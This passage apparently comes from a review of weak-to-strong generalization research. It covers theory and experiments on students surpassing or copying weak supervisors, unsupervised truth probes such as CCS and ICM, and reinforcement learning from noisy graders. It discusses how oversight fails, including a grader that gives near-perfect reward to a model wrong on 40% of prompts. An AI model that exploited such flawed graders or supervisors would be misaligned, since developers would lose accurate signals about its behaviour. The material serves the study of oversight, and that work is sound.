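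| True label of the review | c | Supervisor's error | Bound on the student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds, which come from a tighter version of the formula, correctly indicated where the student would improve. The student also did better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of 16% and 29%. However, estimating c required true labels, and computing its exact value is intractable, so Lang and colleagues used a randomized search.

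### A student that could copy the supervisor but doesn't

Wu and Sahai studied a student that can represent its supervisor exactly. In their model, the supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels m new inputs, where m is much larger than n. The student trains only on the supervisor's labels. Both are linear classifiers with far more features than examples, and each takes the smallest weights that fit its training labels perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights approaches this solution.

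Each model's features vary a lot along a few favoured directions and little along a huge number of unfavoured ones. The true direction is one of the favoured ones for both models. The student has access to all the supervisor's features, but the true direction stands out more in the student's own features.

Variance acts as a filter because it affects both the weights the student learns and the size of new inputs. With few examples per feature, the smallest weights that fit the labels are roughly proportional to the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Compared with a direction of variance 1, a direction of variance λ contributes √λ times as much to this average, and new inputs are √λ times as large along it. The student therefore follows the supervisor's rule with each direction's contribution multiplied by roughly its variance, which strengthens the truth relative to any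 error in low-variance directions.

The conditions compare powers of n. Suppose the student has n^p features and n^r favoured directions, which hold a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. Write p′, q′ and r′ for the supervisor's values. As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls to 50% if

p′ + 1 < 2(q′ + r′),

which means that its favoured directions are too faint for it to learn from n correct labels. The student's accuracy goes to 100% if m grows faster than n^T, and to 50% if m grows more slowly, where

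T = q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)).

The threshold T is low when the supervisor's favoured directions aren't too faint and the student's stand out strongly. The number m also has an upper limit. Wu and Sahai impose part of this limit for technical reasons, but they believe that part is essentially tight.

In one example with n = 100, the student has p = 3, q + r = 2.2 and r = 0.25, and the supervisor has p′ = 2, q′ + r′ = 1.6 and r′ = 0.25. Then T = 2, so the student needs more than about 10,000 weak labels, and the upper limit is about 25,000. The accuracies in the table are approximate calculations for this finite size.

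| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Variance of the three favoured directions, relative to the rest | 6 | 40 |
| Accuracy after training on 100 correct labels | 64% | 60% |
| Accuracy after training on 20,000 of the supervisor's labels | – | 77% |

The supervisor's error in the unfavoured directions is about twice as large as its signal. In the student's predictions, that error is only about a tenth as large as the signal. Most of the student's remaining mistakes come from its limited sample. The student does better with these poor labels than with 100 correct ones. In the limit, it reaches perfect accuracy with the poor labels but does no better than guessing with the correct ones.

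Wu and Sahai add that PCA fails in the same regime, because the overlap between the leading components and the favoured directions tends to zero. At the size in the table, the BBP formula still gives an overlap of about 0.65. Because the favoured directions have 40 times the variance of the others, a leading component would predict the sign of a favoured coordinate on about 94% of new inputs. But we can identify which of the three favoured directions is the true one from the supervisor's labels, and not from PCA.

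In the theorem, the student's accuracy jumps from guessing to perfection, but in Wu and Sahai's simulations, which use 50 correct labels, it rises gradually as the student receives more weak labels. The jump also requires the truth to lie exactly along one of the student's high-variance directions. Otherwise, they argue, accuracy would move between two intermediate levels. They expect the student to imitate the supervisor if the supervisor's error lies in directions where the student's features have intermediate variance, or if there are many more weak labels than features.

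### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student that can copy its supervisor will do so with enough labels and training. Suppose the student can use every direction, but 1% of them, including θ*, have 100 times the variance of the rest. The supervisor is right 60% of the time, and every direction contributes about equally to its mistakes. By time t, gradient descent on the squared error has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the supervisor's rule along a direction with variance λ. With unlimited labels, the student's accuracy changes as follows.

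| Training time t | Learned along high-variance directions | Learned along the rest | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

This is one possible explanation for the students of Burns and colleagues whose accuracy rose and then fell during training.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how much stopping training at the right time can achieve. The supervisor and student are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct labels but has a limited number of units, so all its errors are systematic. The student is infinitely wide and trains on unlimited labels from the supervisor.

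If the target is a single polynomial pattern of degree k in d dimensions and the supervisor has d^α units, with α greater than k, the supervisor's squared error is of order d^(k−α). If training stops at the right time, the student's error is roughly the square of the supervisor's. For d = 100, k = 2 and α = 3, the supervisor's error would be around 0.01 and the student's around 0.0001, ignoring constants. The student learns low-degree patterns first, while the supervisor's errors lie mostly in patterns near the limit of its capacity, which the student learns later. For a period, the student has therefore learned the target but not the errors. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with the supervisor's error.

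Oliveira and Paquette also prove that the student's error can never be lower than the square of the supervisor's error. In two of their examples, the student's error is higher than that square.

- **The supervisor can't represent part of the target.** Suppose α = 3 and about 1/d of the target's energy is in a degree-4 pattern. The supervisor's error is of order 1/d, and so is the lowest error that the student reaches at any stopping time.
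- **Different parts of the target need different stopping times.** Suppose α = 5 and the degree-4 pattern has energy of order d^(−5). The supervisor can represent the whole target, with an error of order d^(−3). But by the time the student has learned the small pattern, it is already copying errors on the main one. Its best error is of order d^(−5) instead of d^(−6).

The theorems are about formulas that approximate the networks' errors. Oliveira and Paquette assume that the approximation becomes exact in high dimensions, and their simulations in up to 28 dimensions closely match the formulas.

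Both networks in this theory are linear in their trained weights, because their first layers never change. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) instead analyses a student that learns its own features. Each input is made of patches, like an image, and contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with random noise. The hard signal appears with either sign, so the linear supervisor can't use it and guesses on examples that contain only the hard signal. The student is a small nonlinear network that could use both signals.

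The examples with both signals make amplification possible. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label them correctly, and the student can learn from those labels what the hard signal means. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 30% of examples contain both signals and 30% contain only the hard one. The supervisor is right on nearly all of the first group and half of the second, so about 75% of the examples that contain the hard signal are labeled correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) shows that such overlapping examples can produce the connections between neighbours that Lang and colleagues' theory requires.

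When data are scarce, the student fits the labels mostly by memorizing the noise in each example. It still learns the hard signal and reaches low error if it has more than a certain number of labels, but not if it has fewer than a similar number. When data are abundant, the student learns both signals before it memorizes much noise. If training stops at the right time, the student predicts the true label even for training examples that the supervisor mislabelled. Oh and colleagues observed, but didn't prove, that accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below with further training. They suggest that once the student fits the correct labels well, the mislabelled examples dominate its updates and it begins to forget the hard signal.

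In the simulation, the supervisor was right 85% of the time. A student with 75 labels stayed close to that, one with 2,000 exceeded it, and one with 20,000 became almost perfect before declining. A test on altered images of handwritten digits, with a fixed length of training, gave a similar but weaker pattern. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, but more accurate by 2.4 points with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. These differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs, in which the student's accuracy had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points.

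### Penalties and features from pretraining

A developer can also restrain the student by penalising large weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three ways a student can then surpass its supervisor. These ways differ in how much they can reduce systematic error.

In one of them, the student only corrects the supervisor's fitting of noise. Suppose the supervisor trains without a penalty on two noisy numerical labels per dimension, and the noise has the same variance as the signal. Its squared error is then 1, no better than always predicting zero. A student with unlimited labels and the right penalty learns to halve every prediction, which reduces the error to 0.5. A supervisor with the best penalty would have reached 0.41 without a student, and Moniri and Hassani prove that no student can beat that supervisor in this way. The student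 has the same direction as the supervisor, so if the labels were yes-or-no verdicts, halving the predictions wouldn't change any verdict.

A student with a different penalty for each direction can beat even a supervisor with the best uniform penalty, if it penalises the directions that contain the supervisor's error more heavily than those that contain the truth. This is mathematically the same as giving the more heavily penalised directions less variance, so it is another form of the filter.

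Their remaining result concerns networks whose features change during training. The task has an easy component that is specific to it and a hard one that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy component. A student that learned the hard component in pretraining can learn the easy one from the supervisor's labels and keep the hard one. Pretraining therefore gives the student a component that the supervisor lacks, whereas in Wu and Sahai's model it affects the result only through the variance of the features.

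### Why Somerstep and colleagues expect fine-tuning to fail

Somerstep and colleagues are much less optimistic. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning on a biased supervisor's labels leaves the student with a lasting error. The mathematics can be right in both cases because the models differ in one decisive assumption.

In Somerstep and colleagues' model, the inputs vary equally in every direction. The only restraint on the student, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, is also equally strong in every direction, so the student learns the supervisor's error no more slowly than the truth. Likewise, if the directions in the early-stopping example all had the same variance, a student starting from zero would be right 60% of the time at every stopping point. In Wu and Sahai's model, the truth has high variance and most of the supervisor's error has low variance, so the same kind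 of training filters the error out.

Somerstep and colleagues' remedy, having the strong model rewrite the labels, is also a filter. They assume that the strong model knows a limited number of concepts, that the correct rule is one of them, and that the supervisor's mistake is perpendicular to all the others. Under these assumptions, they show that replacing the weak labels with the nearest ones that a mixture of these concepts could produce removes most of the error. This is the same kind of projection as in Charikar and colleagues' proof. The developer can't compute it in practice, and the strong model's rewriting only approximates it. The two sides agree that projecting the labels onto what the strong model knows can remove the error, but they disagree about whether fine-tuning does this by itself.

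Somerstep and colleagues also use a stricter definition of success. Most of the other papers only compare the student with its supervisor, but here the student must also beat the strong model before training on weak labels. If the supervisor scores 40%, the original strong model 75% and the fine-tuned student 60%, training has succeeded by the usual definition and failed by theirs. Their definition is the better test for skills that the strong model already shows when prompted. It is less informative when the labels are needed to convey what the developer wants, such as a new style.

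Their experiments suggest that real fine-tuning often doesn't filter out enough of the supervisor's errors. Training GPT-3.5 on maths solutions from three weaker models often made it worse at maths, while training it on rewritten solutions improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, even the rewritten solutions helped only a little. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to learn to answer as a pirate from a small Llama 2 model. GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 on 100 questions that test truthfulness.

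| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten labels | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Weak model trains GPT-3.5, which trains GPT-4o-mini | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The chain of models passed on both the style and the mistakes, while mixing in the strong model's own answers blocked both. Only the rewritten labels passed on one without the other. The last method in the table replaces the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which Somerstep and colleagues couldn't apply because they had no access to the models' weights.

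### Locating the supervisor's errors in a real model

A developer could use a small set of trusted labels to test whether a student's features will filter out a supervisor's errors. They would first rank the directions in the student's activations by variance. They would then train several students on the supervisor's labels, each restricted to a different number of the top directions, and measure their accuracy on the trusted labels. In the filtering example, if the student's 1% were the directions with the highest variance, accuracy would be about 90% with those alone and would fall to 60% as the developer added the rest. If the error lay in the same top directions as the truth, accuracy would stay near 60% however many directions were included.

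This takes far fewer trusted labels than learning the concept from them. With 200 trusted labels, the standard error of each measured accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points. In 10,000 dimensions, a student trained directly on those 200 labels would be correct about 54% of the time, or 77% if the developer already knew which 100 directions to use.

Some published measurements come close to this test. *What Makes a Strong Model?* proves for linear regression that a student copies all of the supervisor's error along the directions the student has learned, and only a small fraction along the others. If the supervisor can't represent part of the truth, a fully trained student loses that part too, even if its own features could represent it. In the paper's experiments on image models, better models needed fewer of their highest-variance directions to retain 90% of their performance on a task,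 and they also recovered more of the performance gap when they learned from a weak supervisor. When a student learned to estimate people's ages from a weaker model's labels, its weights were concentrated in a few directions. These results show which of the student's directions matter for the task, but the supervisor's errors could lie along the same ones. Moniri and Hassani describe a related proposal by Xue and colleagues, in which the gain depends on how much the features the student has learned overlap with those the supervisor hasn't.

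Burns and colleagues' science-question experiment is a more direct test, and its result is discouraging. The student had all of its supervisors' features and more, as in Wu and Sahai's model, but it barely outperformed the supervisors. Their errors apparently lay in directions the student learned easily.

Human errors may be hard to filter for the same reason, since a common misconception could well be a prominent direction in the features of a model trained on human text. We can use trusted labels to test for this only on tasks that somebody can check, and the supervisor's errors may lie in other directions on harder tasks.

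## Finding the right concept without labels

If a supervisor's errors lie along directions that the student learns easily, a developer could ignore the labels and look for the intended concept in the model's activations. Several methods look for truth this way, using unlabeled questions. In practice they are spectral estimates, or close to it, so they share two limits of PCA. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction, and the strongest direction may not be truth.

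### Truth as a principal component

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) build contrast pairs by writing out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true. They record the model's activations on both, then subtract the average activation over all "Yes" texts from the activation for each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes the difference between the two words. Taking the difference within each pair then cancels much of what the texts share, such as their topic.

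What remains for question i is roughly

s·v_i·θ* + other features + noise.

Here θ* is the direction along which the model represents truth, s is the strength of that representation, and v_i is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. A table of a crowd's answers has the same form, with the true labels multiplied by a second hidden vector, plus noise. The leading principal component of the differences estimates θ*, and projecting the differences onto it sorts the questions into two groups.

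Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), adds some logic. It trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true and minimises

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. The leading principal component alone reached 70.1%, so the logical constraints added only about one point.

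Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* why the two methods are so similar. The second term of the CCS loss pulls the probe toward directions of high variance, as PCA does. They replaced the loss with an eigenvector problem, whose solution is the direction along which the two activations in a pair most nearly cancel when added, relative to how much they vary. The eigenvector matches CCS where CCS is reliable, and it doesn't depend on a random start. On one dataset, CCS scored from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts, and the eigenvector scored 82%.

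### What it costs to settle the sign

None of these methods can tell which of the two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possible accuracies, which takes correct answers to work out. They suggest that conjunctions could settle the matter without labels in principle. (A statement "A and B" can't be true more often than A is.)

Weak labels can also settle it, and cheaply. Suppose the direction sorts every question correctly and the raters are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Over n labels, the correct sign leads by 0.2n agreements on average, with a standard deviation of 0.98√n. For 95% confidence the lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

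n = (1.645 × 0.98 / 0.2)² ≈ 65.

The number of dimensions doesn't appear. In 10,000 dimensions, a student that averages the same raters' labels needs about 41,000 labels just to match the raters' accuracy.

A less accurate direction agrees less often with the labels, so its sign costs more.

| Accuracy of the direction, with the right sign | Labels needed at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65 |
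| 90% | 100 |
| 80% | 190 |
| 70% | 420 |
| 60% | 1,700 |

If raters are wrong more often than right on these questions, they will choose the wrong sign, and more labels will make that choice look more certain. The correct sign can also differ between kinds of statements. Schouten and Bloem found a direction in the model Llama 2 that tracks whether the underlying claim is true, even when the sentence negates it. A sign chosen from labels on affirmative sentences alone would be wrong for every negated sentence.

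### When truth isn't the strongest direction

Schouten and Bloem also classified statements with each of the first five principal components of the contrast differences. The table shows some cases where the first component failed.

| Dataset | Where they read the activations | First component | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | Full stop | 51% | 97% (second) |
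| Amazon reviews | Full stop | 53% | 92% (second) |
| Comparisons | Full stop | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| COPA, plausible causes and effects | Answer | 54% | 71% (second) |

The problem of two spikes occurs in a real model. On COPA, the top eigenvector of the paper's own method tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as guests being gracious or going hungry. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Small choices can reorder the components. On the cities data, reading the activations one token earlier, at the answer, gave a first component that scored 99%.

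Where CCS was unreliable, no single eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest. A developer can therefore see from the eigenvalues, without labels, that the data contain several candidate concepts, but can't tell which one is truth.

The logic in CCS doesn't single out truth either, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, both terms of the loss are zero if a probe gives the "Yes" text probability 1 and the "No" text probability 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so the team ran experiments.

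Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. PCA and many of the CCS probes then sorted the prompts by that word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more natural version, the prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers caution that the probes may only have detected whether two sentiment words matched. When the prompt merely implied Alice's views, nearly half of the CCS probes still followed them, but PCA mostly gave the correct answers, so a rival feature has to be prominent to replace the intended one.

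### Searching for coherent labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches over labels instead of directions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The pretrained model computes the probabilities with the other labelled examples in its prompt. Marking two different answers to the same maths problem as true, for example, is a contradiction. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

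The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T) if the score falls by Δ. The "temperature" T declines over time, so the search becomes less likely to accept changes that lower the score. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the final labels.

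A simplified version of ICM shows the link with PCA. Suppose each pair of examples has a similarity K_ij, and the score is the sum of K_ij·y_i·y_j over all pairs. If the labels y could be any real numbers with a fixed sum of squares, the leading eigenvector of K would maximize the score. Reversing every label would leave this score unchanged. In ICM, the words "True" and "False" distinguish a labeling from its reverse, because the model already assigns some statements a higher probability of being true. The sign therefore comes from pretraining and the prompt. This is consistent with a test in which accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

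The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3 models, except for the CCS column, which gives the accuracy of probes with the better sign and the best layer.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53.0% |
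| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | – |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used an ICM reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

They also built a task on which ICM should fail, where the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the pretrained model connects the sun with quality, so that preference could only have come from a supervisor.

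*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al.) gives reasons to discount the main results somewhat. Prompts containing a few examples with *random* labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Repeatedly feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83–100%. Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what the task is. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA also used the true labels to decide which answers had to match, which leaks label information. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, so ICM can also need early stopping. Increasing the training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 added roughly ten points when the labels were correct, but mostly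 didn't help the simple unsupervised methods.

### Three harder tests

These benchmarks also have convenient properties that real oversight may lack. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which another feature is more salient than truth, true and false items are not equally common, or some items have no right answer. They tested prompting methods and probes on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

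**Salient rivals.** The smaller model had to pick the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from two options. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Most lost less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than two when the tense changed. The LIAR dataset contains political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, every method except ensembles of principal components followed political leaning more closely than correctness. On Civil Comments, a set of news-site comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. All but one of the methods tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

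The failures on LIAR and Civil Comments are worrying because the only guidance the unsupervised methods had was the concept's name in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes, as a remedy, sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the professor prompts and saw no appreciable improvement.

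**Unequal classes.** Centring the activations removes whatever is constant across the data. If a share q of the items are true, the truth component keeps only 4q(1 − q) of the variance it has in balanced data. At q = 0.99 that is 4%, and by the BBP formula PCA would need about 640 times as many samples to detect it. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on the Ctrl-Z dataset, which contains sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random safe sequence scores above a random malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only easy-to-hard training on the larger model exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87. That method scored 0.67 on the smaller model, and it doesn't use the unbalanced data.

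Centring can't be the whole explanation, though. When the GSM8K training data contained only incorrect solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. With only correct solutions, both methods did much worse. On Ctrl-Z, performance was low even with balanced data. Their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this to salient features such as answer length.

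**Normative political claims.** The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, which a good method should be unsure about. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none was much less confident on the political claims than on the maths. One prompting method marked all the politically liberal claims as correct.

None of these scores account for the sign problem. For fully unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC. A developer who guessed the sign would turn a score of 0.8 into 0.2 half the time. Choosing the sign by AUROC is a reasonable simplification, since a few hundred weak labels are usually enough to determine it, but it means the probes did badly even with this help.

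### Letting weak labels choose

The right direction is often present but not ranked first, so one could use unlabelled data to list candidates and weak labels to choose among them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a similar arrangement. It treats coherence under the pretrained model as a regulariser, a preference that limits overfitting when labels are few, and so describes the whole pipeline as semi-supervised.

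In the ideal case, choosing among candidates takes few labels. Suppose one candidate is exactly right, the others are unrelated to it, and raters are right 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to any candidate. The developer keeps the candidate and sign that agree with the most labels. To choose correctly with 95% confidence, about 380 labels are enough for ten candidates, 590 for a hundred and 810 for a thousand.

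Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal to list the few features that behave like truth and identify the model's own knowledge among them. They object that a language model probably represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, so there would be many candidates. By the figures above, the number of candidates is a minor obstacle, but a candidate that matches the raters' mistakes is a serious one.

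The raters' labels pick out the right direction only if they agree with it more often than with any other candidate. The earlier supervisor mostly judged by length, so those labels agree with the honesty direction on 60% of items and with the length direction on 90%, and they pick out length. Labels from raters who share a misconception would pick out that misconception in the same way if the model has a feature for it.

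The choice also fails if the right direction isn't on the list, as with the poems about the sun. We then pick the best of the wrong candidates, and we can't detect the mistake from the level of agreement. Agreement of 54% could mean that raters with 60% accuracy are judging a direction with 70% accuracy, or the reverse. Imperfect candidates are also harder to tell apart. In COPA, the second component scored 71% and the fourth 60%. If the two components' errors are independent, choosing the second with 95% confidence takes about 2,600 labels from raters with 60% accuracy.

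Canavan and colleagues ran the experiments closest to this proposal. They combined up to 256 random probes or principal components, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy number comparisons. They also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. The ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, and no combination was reliable across the tests. They didn't use weak labels on the target task itself, so the proposal remains largely untested.

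Trusted labels would make the choice much safer. With ten candidates, one of them perfect, nine correct labels on random items have a more than 95% chance of ruling out all the rivals. Labels are most useful on items where the leading candidates disagree. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no trusted labels exist, a method's failure could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

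## Reinforcement learning from an unreliable grader

The students discussed so far learned from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a set of tests that runs the model's code, a program that compares final answers with an answer key, or another language model.

Two rates describe how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Their difference is the Youden index,

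J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect grader has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a grader that passes wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J. A grader that is right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong answers has J = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

### How the share of wrong answers changes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such a grader does to a model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for teaching language models maths and programming. For each prompt, the model writes a group of attempts, and the grader gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The advantage of an attempt is

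A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. Suppose the group is large and the grader's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. The average reward is then

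q = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR = TPR − Jp,

with standard deviation σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). Correct answers have an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ, and wrong answers have (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ.

The model's parameters set p through a number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z changes the log-probability of a wrong answer by (1 − p) times the increase, and that of a correct answer by −p times the increase. Training pushes z by the average of these two factors, each multiplied by its advantage and by how often that kind of answer occurs:

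p·(1 − p)·(−J(1 − p)/σ) + (1 − p)·(−p)·(Jp/σ) = −J·p(1 − p)/σ.

Since p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of z, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η·J·p²(1 − p)²/σ(p),

where η is the learning rate.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", because noise changes how fast learning goes but not where it ends. They estimate that learning takes about twice as many steps with a grader at J = 0.5 as with a perfect one. That is right when half the answers are wrong, but the delay grows as wrong answers become rare. If this grader errs equally often on correct and wrong answers, learning at p = 0.01 is about nine times slower than with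 a perfect grader.

This threshold is at chance and depends only on the sign of J. When J is negative, more training only makes the model worse. The BBP threshold instead depends on the signal's strength relative to the noise, so more data can lift a weak signal above it.

The equation describes an average over very many attempts. Real groups are small, which adds random fluctuations that Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. When J is small, these fluctuations can outweigh the push for a long time.

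The outcome also changes if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting version. The error rate then settles where the penalty balances the reward, at a level that depends on J. Suppose the model starts with a 50% error rate and the penalty is weak enough for a perfect grader to reduce errors to 7%. With J = 0.2, the error rate settles at about 30%, however long training continues.

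### Correct answers have to occur first

If the model never answers a prompt correctly, p = 1 and the rate is zero for every grader, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen approaches the model already has but can't reliably create new ones.

The model therefore needs a form of warm start, and a good one matters more when the grader is noisy. When correct answers are rare and the grader sometimes passes wrong ones, the push is proportional to the square of the share of correct answers. Similarly, for a label with information exponent 3, the push is proportional to the square of the overlap. The table gives the time the equation predicts for correct answers to reach 50%, in units of 1/η.

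| Correct answers at the start | Perfect grader | Grader with J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 265 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 24,500 |

The theory treats every prompt separately. In a real model, training on easier prompts can make correct answers to harder ones more likely, so the waiting times may be shorter.

### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random to produce a chosen J. Each result is the average of five runs on 594 other problems.

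| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction agrees with the sign of J in every row, which supports the threshold at J = 0. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models trained with noisy graders were still well behind the one trained with a perfect grader, so the experiment does not show whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the final accuracy.

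At J = 0.3, passing wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, and the equation's σ explains this better than the paper does. Early on, when most attempts are wrong, a grader that passes 70% of the wrong ones produces rewards that vary a lot, and dividing by this variation weakens the push. At the starting error rate of 87%, the push is 2.3 times as strong with false rejections as with false passes if groups are very large, and about 1.25 times as strong in groups of eight. The paper connects the result to the theory's prediction for late training, but the theory predicts that false rejections do more harm at that stage, because they slow the removal of the last errors.

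The near-total collapse at J = −0.1 is more than the theory would suggest for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, making the effective J even lower.

### Two graders with 60% accuracy

Suppose one grader has J = 0.2 on every prompt. Another grades every answer correctly on 60% of prompts and every answer incorrectly on the other 40%. If correct and wrong answers are equally common to begin with, both graders are right 60% of the time and have J = 0.2 over all prompts combined.

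The equation predicts that training with the first grader eliminates errors on every prompt, while training with the second eliminates them on 60% of prompts and makes every answer wrong on the rest. The table shows how training proceeds if the model starts with half its answers wrong on every prompt and learns each prompt separately.

| Training time (units of 1/η) | Accuracy, J = 0.2 everywhere | Accuracy, split grader | Reward, J = 0.2 everywhere | Reward, split grader |
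|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 60% | 57% | 52% | 85% |
| 10 | 72% | 59% | 54% | 96% |
| 100 | 97% | 60% | 59% | 100% |

At first the two models improve equally. Later the split grader gives almost perfect rewards to a model that is wrong on 40% of prompts, while the nearly perfect model gets a reward of 59%. A developer who chose between the two by reward would pick the worse model.

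A real experiment had a much better result than this example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect graders. In one of them, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard maths test. Without flips, it reached 75.9%.

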